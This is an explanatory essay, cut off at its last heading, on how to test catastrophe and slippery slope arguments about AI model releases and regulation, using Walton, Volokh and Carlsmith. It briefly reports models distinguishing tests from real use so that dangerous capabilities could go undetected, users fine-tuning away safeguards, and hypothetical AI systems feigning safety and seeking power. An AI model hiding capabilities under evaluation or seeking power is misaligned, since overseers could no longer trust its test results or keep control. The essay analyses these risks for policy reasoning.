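# How to test arguments about AI catastrophe in policy and model release decisions

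## What is a catastrophe argument, and what makes one valid?

A catastrophe argument is an argument that someone should take or avoid an action because the alternative would lead to very severe harm. In disputes over AI, the action is usually releasing an AI system or passing a law that would restrict one. Writers differ on how severe the harm has to be. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical arguments about AI risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reserves "catastrophic" for globally devastating harm and for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. An epidemic that killed a hundred thousand people in one country might fall short of that standard, though most legislators would call it a catastrophe.

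A catastrophe argument is a form of what the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*, calls argument from negative consequences: if someone brings A about, bad consequences will plausibly occur, so A should not happen. A physician makes an everyday argument of this kind when telling a patient to eat less salt because salt raises blood pressure. A catastrophe argument involves a much worse harm and usually more steps leading to it. It consists of a first step within someone's control, some number of intermediate steps, the harm itself, and a recommendation about the first step.

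A catastrophe argument is a chain argument if it reaches the harm through several intermediate steps. In a domino argument, each event causes the next. In a slippery slope argument, the first decision makes later and worse decisions harder to refuse, until the decision-maker loses control. *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument* (Walton, 2015) treats the slippery slope argument as a special kind of argument from negative consequences.

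### Models and releases

Most of the AI systems in these disputes are general-purpose models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but most come without the training data and training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

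A developer that keeps a model's weights private and sells access over the internet can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot monitor or block the use of copies already downloaded, and it cannot recall them. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group first and to more people as evidence of safety comes in. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar approach for open-weight models, tying the degree of openness to risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

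A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules tying safeguards or release to measured capability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### An example in five steps

Here is a catastrophe argument against publishing the weights of a frontier model.

1. A developer publishes the model's weights.
2. Users remove its safeguards.
3. Someone with ill intent gets help from it that he could not get otherwise.
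4. He causes an outbreak of disease.
5. Very many people die.

So the developer should not publish the weights.

The developer controls only step 1. Steps 2 to 4 are the intermediate steps, step 5 is the harm, and the last line is the recommendation. The safeguards in step 2 include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which users can undo by training it further, known as fine-tuning. This is a domino argument, because each event is supposed to cause the next. A chain's driver is whatever moves it from one step to the next, and it can change along the way. Here, the driver is the ease of modifying a downloaded file between steps 1 and 2, and one man's determination between steps 3 and 4.

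### Making the example valid

In logic, "valid" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises don't have to be true. For example, it is valid to argue that all toasters are time-travel devices because all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold is a time-travel device.

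The five-step example, as it stands, is not. It lists five events and then says what a developer should do. Nothing in the list states that one event leads to another: all five could happen in that order by coincidence, with the man getting his help from the model and his outbreak from a stolen laboratory sample. Nor does anything in the list connect deaths with duties. Both gaps are easy to fill:

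- If the developer publishes the weights, users will remove the safeguards.
- If users remove the safeguards, someone with ill intent will get help that he could not get otherwise.
- If he gets that help, he will cause an outbreak.
- If he causes an outbreak, very many people will die.
- A developer should not do anything that will lead to very many deaths.

Now the conclusion follows. The first four premises have the forms "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and "if D then E", so together they imply "if A then E". The fifth turns that result into a recommendation. Anyone who accepts all five premises and still wants the weights published is contradicting themselves.

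Anyone can make an argument valid in this sense by adding the premise that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. A critic who calls a catastrophe argument invalid therefore seldom weakens it much, because its defender can easily repair it. The repair is still worth making, because it means writing down everything the defender has to believe, and some of that may look weak once stated.

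The "users" in step 2 and the "someone" in step 3 are probably different people. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But the person who would gain most from a model's help with biology is presumably a novice without those resources. The argument therefore needs another premise to connect step 2 to step 3. One candidate, also noted in their framework, is that a single stripped copy can circulate once it exists. Whether a copy would reach the person in step 3, and whether he could run it, are questions of fact missing from the original five steps.

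The fifth premise also needs revision, because it ignores what happens if the developer withholds the weights. Open weights are useful in research, in cyber defence and in places where sensitive data must stay on site, and Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. A more careful premise would forbid an action only if its results are worse than those of refraining. The argument then needs a premise about what refraining would lead to. For example, if another developer is going to publish an equally capable model next month, the outbreak may happen even if this developer refrains.

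Once an argument's missing premises are stated, people dispute its premises far more often than its logic. One person thinks the attacker's skill matters more than safeguards, another thinks the help a model would give is already publicly available, and a third puts more weight on the benefits.

### Soundness, and arguments that new facts can defeat

An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The toaster argument is valid but unsound. We can't establish that the five-step example is sound in this strict sense when the decision is made, because one premise is that the man *will* cause an outbreak if he gets the help, and nobody can know that in advance.

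The obvious remedy is to weaken the premises. "If he gets that help, he will usually cause an outbreak" allows for exceptions, and evidence might even support it. But an argument built from premises with "usually" in them is no longer valid, because the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. Penguins are birds and birds usually fly, but penguins do not. A catastrophe argument can fail in the same way. Suppose that most groups that obtained expert help with a weapon went on to use it, and that all of them had laboratories and money. We can infer little from that record about a man with a downloaded model and a garage, because he may not be a typical case.

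An argument with premises like these can still be good. It is defeasible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains as rationally compelling without being deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but further information can remove that support. Every prediction is defeasible, because anyone making one must presume that no unknown factor will interfere. Calling a catastrophe argument "sound" can therefore only mean that the evidence supports every step well. Bales and colleagues similarly ask readers to treat the arguments they survey as cases for plausibility, rather than for proof or very high probability.

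The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. For example, suppose we think a wall is red because it looks red. A can of white paint labelled with the wall's address would be a rebutting defeater, since it suggests that the wall is white. If we learned instead that the lamp lighting the wall is red, that would be an undercutting defeater, because a white wall would also look red in that light, though the wall might still be red.

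Both kinds of defeater appear in arguments about models. Step 3 is the claim that the man gets help he could not get otherwise, and a comparable model already free to download would be a rebutting defeater for it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found its new open-weight model only 1.2 percentage points behind its frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that other open-weight models of the time scored about the same. At least for the skills the test covers, a result like that reduces the marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it.

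Undercutting defeaters more often concern the tests themselves. If a model had seen the test questions in training, its high score would be poor evidence that it can help anyone, even though it might be able to. Reassuring results can be undercut too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This weakens any argument for release that relies on a test finding no such capabilities, although the model may still be harmless.

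A defeasible argument can be stronger or weaker, depending on what else is known. An argument against release that was strong in January can be weak by June because a rival has published something better, even if nobody made a mistake in January.

### Bad arguments, false alarms and missed warnings

Suppose a critic shows that step 3 fails, because everything the model could tell the man is in a standard textbook. The weights might still be unsafe to publish, because the model might be dangerous in some way that the argument doesn't cover. Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it is bad is itself a fallacy, which logicians call the argument from fallacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example of a bad argument with a true conclusion: all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. The reasoning is invalid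 because people who aren't popes also live at the Vatican, but John Paul II was a pope.

People on both sides are prone to this fallacy. Refuting a poor argument that a model is harmless does not show that the model is dangerous. A refutation removes one reason for a belief. If nobody had any other reason, confidence should return to where it stood before the argument appeared. If people with strong motives to find a good argument repeatedly fail, that is arguably also some evidence against the claim.

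The quality of a warning also does not always match its outcome. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. A missed warning is one that people disregarded and that proved right. Asbestos is a standard case of a missed warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators long disregarded the danger for lack of scientific proof, and that when proof of the link to lung disease came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. An example of a false alarm is the belief, held for many years, that forest fires always harm the environment. Ecologists now deny this, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) note in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*.

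The words "even if nobody had acted" make false alarms hard to identify. If the developer withholds the weights and no outbreak follows, the warning may have been a false alarm or may have prevented the outbreak. If the developer publishes the weights and no outbreak follows, that is better evidence of a false alarm, though luck could also explain it. Even a well-supported argument can turn out to be a false alarm, because defeasible support doesn't guarantee that the harm will occur.

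Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Both sides use the form

People who want a model withheld argue that releasing it would give a dangerous tool to anyone who wants it, that someone would eventually use it, and that the result would be a disaster. People who want to stop a law argue that regulation would slow the country's developers, that a rival power would overtake them, and that the country would lose control of the most important technology of the age. Both are chain arguments with a first step, intermediate steps, a severe harm and a recommendation, and every distinction above applies to both.

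Aristotle, whom Walton quotes, observed that an argument from consequences can be used to encourage an action or to discourage it. His example was education, which one can argue for because it brings wisdom or against because it brings envy.

A catastrophe argument becomes a practical problem when its premises claim too little. The philosopher Neil Manson examined what he called the catastrophe principle, on which the mere possibility that an activity leads to catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy. His objection, as Turner and Hartzell report it, is that the remedy might always lead to catastrophe too. For example, releasing an AI model could lead to an outbreak, but withholding it could leave the world without a vaccine that the model would have helped design. A developer following the rule would have to both release the model and withhold it.

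Some statements about the consequences of a law are threats, though they resemble catastrophe arguments. When a company tells legislators that it will withdraw its products if they pass a bill, Walton classes that as an argument from threat, because the company is committing itself to bring about the bad consequence. Whether the company has the means and the will to carry out the threat matters more than evidence about causes. Legislators can also bargain with the company, which they cannot do when the predicted harm is an epidemic.

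## When is a slippery slope or domino argument sound?

One argument against legalising cannabis is that more people would smoke it and get lung disease. Another is that people would become more relaxed about harder drugs, so a later government might legalise heroin. Walton takes both arguments from the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, who count only the heroin argument as a slippery slope argument. The lung disease argument is a plain argument from bad consequences, because smoke damages lungs whatever a later government decides. In the heroin argument, the harm comes only through a second, worse decision that the first one makes easier.

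A domino argument also has several steps, but it doesn't depend on anyone finding a later decision harder to refuse. In *Living on a Slippery Slope*, LaFollette (2005) describes someone who sets off explosives on a Swiss mountain, causing an avalanche that kills the villagers below. A month-long timer would make the deaths slightly less certain, because other people would have a chance to intervene, but the deaths would still be an ordinary effect of an ordinary cause.

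Testing a domino argument requires evidence about how the world works, while testing a slippery slope argument requires evidence about how people will decide later, when their costs, habits and opinions may have changed. The argument against publishing a model's weights can take either form. The domino version is that publishing them would start a chain of events that ends in an outbreak. The slippery slope version might be that this model is harmless, but publishing its weights would lead customers to expect published weights, which would make it harder for the developer to withhold a dangerous model next year. Measuring what this year's model can do would settle much of the domino argument but almost none of the slippery slope argument.

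Walton warns that students who have just learned the term "slippery slope" tend to apply it to every argument from bad consequences. Since textbooks usually list it among the fallacies, the label can put speakers on the defensive when they have made no mistake.

### Six premises and an offer of heroin

Walton proposes a scheme with six premises that every slippery slope argument should fit. In his example, someone offers a student, Alice, free heroin at a party, and her father, Bob, tries to persuade her to refuse.

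1. The initial premise is that someone is considering a first action. Alice is thinking about trying heroin.
2. The sequential premise is that this action would lead to a second, the second to a third, and so on. Alice would probably take the drug again, perhaps for a while without visible harm.
3. The indeterminacy premise is that the sequence contains a grey zone, whose beginning and end nobody can locate. Some people become addicted very easily, while others control their use for a long time.
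4. The control premise is that the person can stop until some unknown point in the grey zone. At first, Alice could simply refuse the next dose.
5. The loss of control premise is that after that point she can't stop. Alice would be addicted.
6. The catastrophic outcome premise is that the sequence ends in something to avoid if at all possible. Alice could lose her family, her career, her health or her life.

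The conclusion is that Alice should not take the first dose.

Bob's argument has two drivers. Pleasure moves Alice from the first dose to the next few, and withdrawal symptoms keep her taking the drug once her body depends on it. Pleasure supports the sequential premise, and withdrawal supports the loss of control premise. Walton treats drivers as optional supporting premises, but a reader who can't find one has little reason to believe that one step leads to the next.

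The grey zone explains why Alice should refuse at the start instead of planning to stop in time. If she knew that addiction began with the tenth dose, she could take nine. But a vague boundary alone doesn't make a slippery slope. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, but a person removing grains one at a time can stop whenever they like, and nothing terrible happens if they don't. A vague boundary also doesn't show that the two ends are the same, since a million grains are a heap and one grain isn't.

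Bob's argument is reasonable because doctors have observed tolerance, craving and withdrawal in many heroin users. Walton acknowledges that it is defeasible, since medical treatment sometimes gets people off the drug. LaFollette made up a deliberately absurd argument that two devoted parents should not go out to dinner without their children, because they would move on to bigger treats and end up mortgaging the children's education to pay for a cruise. This argument also has a first step, a sequence and a terrible end, but we know many parents who go out to dinner without losing the ability to stop spending.

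Read literally, the loss of control premise requires that the person be *compelled* to continue. Few political decisions would meet this requirement, because governments can repeal laws and companies can cancel projects. A weaker premise, that stopping becomes much harder or much less likely, fits more real cases. But then the end of the sequence is only probable, and each additional uncertain step makes it less probable.

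### Arguments with the middle left out

In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. The procedure is meant to prevent diseases that children inherit through their mothers' mitochondria. Opponents called approval the first step on the road to "designer babies". *The Economist* answered that approving one procedure doesn't mean automatically approving others.

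Walton calls such arguments compressed because they contain only a first step and a last step. He judges that the magazine answered its opponents' objection well enough as they had stated it. The exchange is a stalemate until somebody improves the objection by saying which procedures would come next, who would approve them, and why those people would find it hard to refuse.

People who make slippery slope or domino arguments should spell out the steps between the first event and the outcome they predict. If someone else fills in those steps, the speaker may not accept the result. For example, someone who says that a release is "the first step towards losing control of AI" could be thinking of copycat releases by rivals, public indifference, or a technical process that involves no further decisions. Someone who says that a reporting rule is "the first step towards government control of research"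 also leaves out the steps.

### How one decision makes another more likely

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope more broadly in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that *other people* will later make a decision you oppose. This definition requires neither a grey zone nor a point of no return.

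In a simple model of politics, slippery slopes should be rare. Suppose 30% of voters want no police cameras on the street, 40% want cameras with strict limits on their use, and 30% want cameras without limits. The middle group can vote with one side to install the cameras and with the other to keep the limits. Volokh's mechanisms are ways that installing the cameras could still lead to cameras without limits.

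In a cost-lowering slope, the first decision makes the second cheaper. Suppose 20% of voters oppose cameras on principle, 20% want cameras only if the police delete recordings quickly and don't use face recognition, and 60% want archives and face recognition too. Suppose also that 30% of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for full surveillance would get only 42% of the vote. A proposal for limited cameras would get 56%, because it would also win the 14% of voters who want only limited cameras and accept the cost. Once the city has paid for the cameras, nobody objects to the cost any more and full surveillance gets 60%, so the voters who wanted limited cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

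Volokh's other example is gun registration, which would let a government know whose homes to search if it later banned guns. To show that one decision led to another in this way, we would need evidence that the first made the second easier to carry out, and that enough people had opposed the second only because it was hard to carry out. Volokh notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

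An enforcement need slope begins with a rule that people evade. For example, half of voters might support a strictly enforced ban on marijuana, which isn't enough to change the law, while 60% would support a mildly enforced one. After the mild ban passes, many people ignore it. Some voters who never wanted a ban dislike open lawbreaking even more, and with their support strict enforcement now gets 60%. Volokh overlooked this kind of slope when he wrote in favour of cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers might wear floppy hats and sunglasses, which would create pressure to fine the car's owner instead. Widespread evasion is evidence for this kind of slope if there is also a group of voters who would prefer either no law or a strictly enforced one to a law that many people ignore.

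In an attitude-altering slope, people take the existence of a law as a sign that it is right. After September 11, 2001, Congress debated whether the police needed a warrant to track which websites people visited. About twenty years earlier, the Supreme Court had allowed the police to track dialled telephone numbers without one. Most people on both sides argued about how closely the internet resembled the telephone, and few asked whether the telephone decision had been correct. Volokh conjectures that this happens more often when a question is complicated, when voters have no strong views on it, and when they trust the institution that decided it. Surveys before and after the first decision could show whether opinions about the second one changed.

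A small change tolerance slope occurs when people pay little attention to each step because it is small. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters would not study it closely, newspapers would hardly cover it, and anyone who fought it hard would look like an extremist. A series of such bans could add up to a law that voters would have rejected as a single proposal. Good evidence of this kind of slope would be a record of small steps that passed with little debate after a proposal for the whole package had failed.

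In all four cases, it is hard to show that the second decision would not have happened without the first. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, said that its restriction on cigarette machines was not a slippery slope towards a total ban on smoking in public places. In 2000 the commission banned smoking in all places of public accommodation, including restaurants and bars. The official's prediction was wrong, but attitudes to smoking might have changed just as much without the earlier rule.

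These mechanisms apply to AI laws as well as AI releases. Suppose a critic argues that requiring developers to report large training runs would lead to government licensing. The government would learn from the reports whom to license, much as it would learn from gun registration who owns guns, so a cost-lowering slope is possible. But the critic has to show that a large group now opposes licensing mainly because it would be hard to administer.

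### How a series of sensible comparisons can go wrong

People in politics and law usually have to justify what they do. According to Rizzo and Whitman in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a slippery slope in these fields is therefore a series of arguments, where accepting one makes people more likely to accept another. To predict a slide, we have to know both the facts of the first case and which reasons future decision-makers will find persuasive.

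One slippery slope process combines the puzzle of the heap with respect for precedent. Suppose all possible cases lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 is the clearest case against. Decision-makers treat two cases as similar if they differ by less than 0.1. They take the action in a case at 0.95, where it is plainly right, then follow precedent at 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and so on, until they take it at 0.1, where it is plainly wrong. Each case was similar to the one before it, but the decision-makers wrongly assumed that if A resembles B and B resembles C, then A resembles C.

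Decisions about open-weight models could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer publishes each new model if its marginal risk is small. Each publication then raises the baseline for the next one, so twenty models could each pass and together add a great deal of risk. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival would reveal the total increase.

Rizzo and Whitman also describe how two policies that each have majority support can lead to a result almost nobody wanted. In their example, 51% of voters want more generous welfare. Once they have it, a different 51% want to restrict immigration so that newcomers can't claim it. Only 2% of voters belong to both majorities, and the other 98% would have preferred the original situation to the combination.

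They consider three objections to slippery slope arguments and think none of them always succeeds. One, the automaton objection, is that these arguments treat our future selves as machines who can't refuse a bad proposal when it arrives. Volokh has a good answer: the people deciding later may be different people, or the same people facing different costs. Another, the imputation objection, is that nobody would find the first step attractive if it really led to disaster. The welfare example is a counterexample, because voters can fail to foresee how other voters will react.

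The presentism objection is harder to dismiss, because people who later approve of something we now find unacceptable may have learned something. Volokh observes that the two sides may disagree about whether such a change is learning or desensitisation. A patient who comes to trust an AI system's diagnoses after years of accurate results has learned something, but one who trusts them because the clinic no longer offers anything else has only got used to them. Anyone making a slippery slope argument therefore has to give a reason to think that the later approval would be a mistake.

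Rizzo and Whitman also distinguish the slippery slope *argument* from the slippery slope *event*. A persuasive argument may stop people from taking the first step, so the event never happens. This is one reason false alarms are hard to identify.

### The case for giving up slippery slope arguments

LaFollette accepts that some slippery slope arguments are good but recommends avoiding them in public debate, mainly because the good ones are unnecessary. A counsellor who tells a recovering alcoholic not to have even one drink can point out that every earlier attempt at "just one" led back to heavy drinking. That evidence is enough to support the advice, so the counsellor doesn't need to mention slopes. If there were no such history, the advice would be too cautious, since many people drink and never become alcoholics.

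LaFollette also objects to how people have used slippery slope arguments. Defenders of slavery in the United States warned that freedom for Black people would lead to Black governors and judges. Thomas Taylor mocked Mary Wollstonecraft's case for women's rights by arguing that animals would be next. They all foresaw further change, and part of what the defenders of slavery feared did happen. Their mistake was to assume that the final outcome would be bad. Since people use slippery slope arguments to oppose change, he thinks these arguments tend to protect current moral opinions, including the wrong ones.

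His point about very severe outcomes is especially relevant to AI. The severity of an outcome makes it more important to investigate whether an action could lead to it, but is not evidence that it could. For example, some people argue that a meltdown would be so terrible that the mere risk of one is reason enough to avoid nuclear power. Nobody objects to educating the poor on the ground that it might lead to a meltdown, although the meltdown would be just as terrible. We take the nuclear argument seriously only because we have evidence of a causal connection between nuclear power and meltdowns.

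His recommendation partly depends on a narrow definition. He counts something as a slippery slope argument only if it moves through small analogous steps, and he reclassifies the well-supported cases as inductive generalisations or ordinary causal arguments, so the remaining ones are unsurprisingly weak. Volokh's camera example is a causal account of how one vote changes the next, and it would be odd to discard it because it is called a slippery slope. LaFollette's advice works better as a test of whether any evidence remains once the words "slippery slope" are removed.

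### A worked case: handing decisions to AI

Some people fear that humanity will lose control of AI through a long series of decisions to let AI systems do a little more, without any dramatic takeover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" path to catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing power, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative path, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, build up and interact. They weaken society until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes it to collapse.

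The argument that AI harms could build up into a catastrophe is closer to a domino argument than to a slippery slope argument, because it doesn't assume that later decisions become harder to refuse. It depends on whether the harms reinforce one another faster than people repair them. For example, a wave of AI-assisted fraud may make the next wave less damaging if it leads banks to check payments more carefully, but more damaging if it mainly leads people to stop trusting banks.

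*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes something closer to a slippery slope. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, buy, vote, fight and pay taxes. As AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. No AI system has to rebel for this to happen. The table sets out the argument using Walton's scheme, with a judgement of how well the evidence supports each part.

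| Premise or driver | In the delegation argument | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Initial premise | Companies, governments and individuals are deciding whether to hand more work to AI systems | Strong: they make such decisions every day |
| Sequential premise | Small handovers lead to larger ones, until major institutions hardly need people | Good for the early steps, speculative for the last ones |
| Driver: competition | Organisations that delegate beat those that don't | Good where AI is cheaper or better, weaker where laws or customers require a person |
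| Driver: dependence | Organisations lose the staff and skills needed to take the work back | Plausible for one organisation, little evidence for a whole society |
| Driver: lost leverage | Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them | Suggestive comparisons only |
| Indeterminacy premise | Nobody can tell which handover is one too many | Good: there is no agreed measure |
| Control premise | People can still reverse the handovers | Good for single organisations, doubtful for all of them together |
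| Loss of control premise | After some point, people can't recover their influence | Weak: mostly theoretical |
| Catastrophic outcome premise | Humanity permanently loses influence over its future | A value judgement that most people would probably accept |

In one hypothetical case, a bank lets an AI system recommend which loans to approve. The system does well, so the bank lets it approve small loans alone, later lets it approve all loans, and dismisses its loan officers. Because the system makes decisions faster than human auditors can check them, the bank buys a second AI system to audit the first. This last step resembles an enforcement need slope, since the earlier handover created the problem that the later one solves. The bank is probably on a cost-lowering slope too, because it has already put its records into a form that AI systems can use.

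The bank may still have control, since it could hire loan officers again, at some expense. But if every bank has done the same thing, few trained officers are left to hire, and a bank that slows down to train new ones may lose customers to its rivals. So the control premise can be true of each bank and false of banks in general. Alice's addiction involves one person, whereas in the delegation argument millions of people and organisations can each still change their own behaviour, but the group as a whole loses control.

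That makes the argument partly what LaFollette calls an argument from cumulative effects. One person walking across a lawn does no harm, but ten thousand will ruin the grass. The remedy is a rule for everyone, because one person staying off the grass makes no difference.

Evidence about lost leverage is indirect. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may preserve people's influence even when the state needs their taxes less. Critics can also argue that people would still have votes and property in an automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues reply that losing influence in one area can weaken it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to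 shape laws, and voters may depend on AI systems to tell them what those laws do.

Walton's conclusion, "Do not take the first step," also needs changing, because here it would mean that nobody should ever delegate anything to an AI system. That would be absurd, and people already do it. Kulveit and colleagues instead call for research and governance to preserve human influence as delegation continues. The practical question is therefore whether people can still stop partway.

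### Could people stop along the way?

Walton considers whether someone can draw a bright line through the grey zone to be one of the most important questions to ask about any slippery slope argument. If someone can, the slide can end at that line. Legislatures and courts draw such lines constantly, so a critic may reasonably expect a workable one even before knowing exactly where it will be.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI version of this objection the checkpoints for intervention argument. It holds that a catastrophe is unlikely because people would first pass many points at which they could notice a problem and correct or stop the systems involved. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the opportunity to intervene doesn't guarantee that anyone will intervene successfully.

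Stock markets have a working checkpoint. Computer programs do much of the trading, too fast for people to follow, but American exchanges temporarily halt all trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020. Everyone knows the threshold in advance and can see when the index reaches it. The exchanges have the authority to stop trading, markets can tolerate a short halt, and no trader gains an advantage by ignoring it.

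Gradual delegation lacks most of these features. No index measures how much influence people have lost, and no institution has authority over every organisation that is delegating. Stopping could be expensive, and whoever stops alone may lose business to those who carry on. Tests of AI systems can give some warning, but a reassuring result may mislead if the model can recognise a test. By the time the harm is obvious, the people who would have to intervene may also be relying on AI systems for their information.

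The checkpoints objection defeats any version of the argument that says the loss of control is inevitable. People have reversed established practices before, including the use of leaded petrol, which was in almost every car. But the objection doesn't show that they would reverse this one, and a critic who relies on it should be able to name a particular checkpoint and the people who would act there. The loss of control premise is therefore possible but poorly supported. The objection also suggests keeping the checkpoints working, which is a more useful recommendation than refusing to delegate. The bank could keep enough loan officers to run the business without its AI system, and practise doing so once a year.

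### Questions to ask

These questions apply equally to an argument against releasing a model and an argument against regulating one.

- Does the harm follow from events alone, or does someone have to make further decisions? If so, who?
- What are the steps between the first and the last, in the speaker's own words?
- What moves people from each step to the next, and what should we already be able to observe if that driver is real?
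- Would the last step be just as likely if nobody took the first?
- When would people no longer be able to stop? Would stopping then be impossible, or only expensive or unpopular?
- Where could someone draw a line, and who would have the power and the motive to enforce it?
- If people later come to accept the outcome, why should we think that they would be wrong?
- Would refusing the first step actually prevent the harm, or do many other people have to refuse as well?
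- Could refusing it start a different slide, towards something equally bad?

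## How likely is the end of a long chain of steps?

The final outcome in a chain argument can be unlikely even when every step has a real driver and good evidence. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of reaching the last is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% per step, it is about 8%.

For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

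where P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose it rains on one day in ten, and referees call off half of all matches on rainy days. Then rain stops a match on one day in twenty. Someone who multiplied the chance of rain by the share of *all* matches that referees call off would get a much smaller number, and it would be wrong.

In the argument against publishing a model's weights, four uncertain steps follow the developer's decision to publish. Suppose, with made-up figures, that there is a 95% chance that users remove the safeguards, then a 30% chance that someone with ill intent gets help he could not get otherwise, a 10% chance that he uses it to cause an outbreak, and a 20% chance that the outbreak kills very many people. The product is 0.57%, or about one in 175. Proving that users will remove the safeguards would raise it only to 0.6%. Learning that someone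 with such help causes an outbreak half the time would raise it to nearly 3%.

The same calculation applies to arguments against laws. If there is a 70% chance that a law slows a country's developers, a 30% chance that a rival then overtakes them, and a 20% chance that the country then permanently loses control of the technology, the chance of all three is 4.2%. In both arguments, adding another uncertain step can only lower the probability, although the extra detail may make the story more convincing. Whether 0.57% or 4.2% is enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting.

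### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. These systems, labelled "powerful planning systems" in the table, also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. He worries that they would seek power in ways nobody intended.

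| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful planning systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
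| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. He multiplies the probabilities of his six premises, rounds the result to about 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

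The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith accepts that a system might pretend to be safer than it is, but it would have to care about being deployed and fool people who were looking for deception. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. On premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, far less than the loss of all human power. A failure on that scale might lead governments to ban the systems responsible.

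Premise 1 is a forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers with a different forecast to use their own number. Raising that number to 100% brings the total only to 8%. Raising premises 3 and 5 to 80% each instead brings it to 21%. So someone who thinks the total is far too low probably disagrees with him about how hard safety is or how well people would respond to early failures, not just about how fast AI is advancing.

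Carlsmith warns readers to put very little trust in the numbers. With low and high estimates for the premises, his result ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also has doubts about the whole exercise, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

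A probability also sounds different depending on whether someone states the chance of disaster or the chance of avoiding it. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which he thought was far too high. The two statements are equivalent, but the 5% figure sounds like a warning while the 95% figure sounds complacent. Carlsmith included versions of the argument framed both ways to reduce this effect.

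### The multiple-stage fallacy

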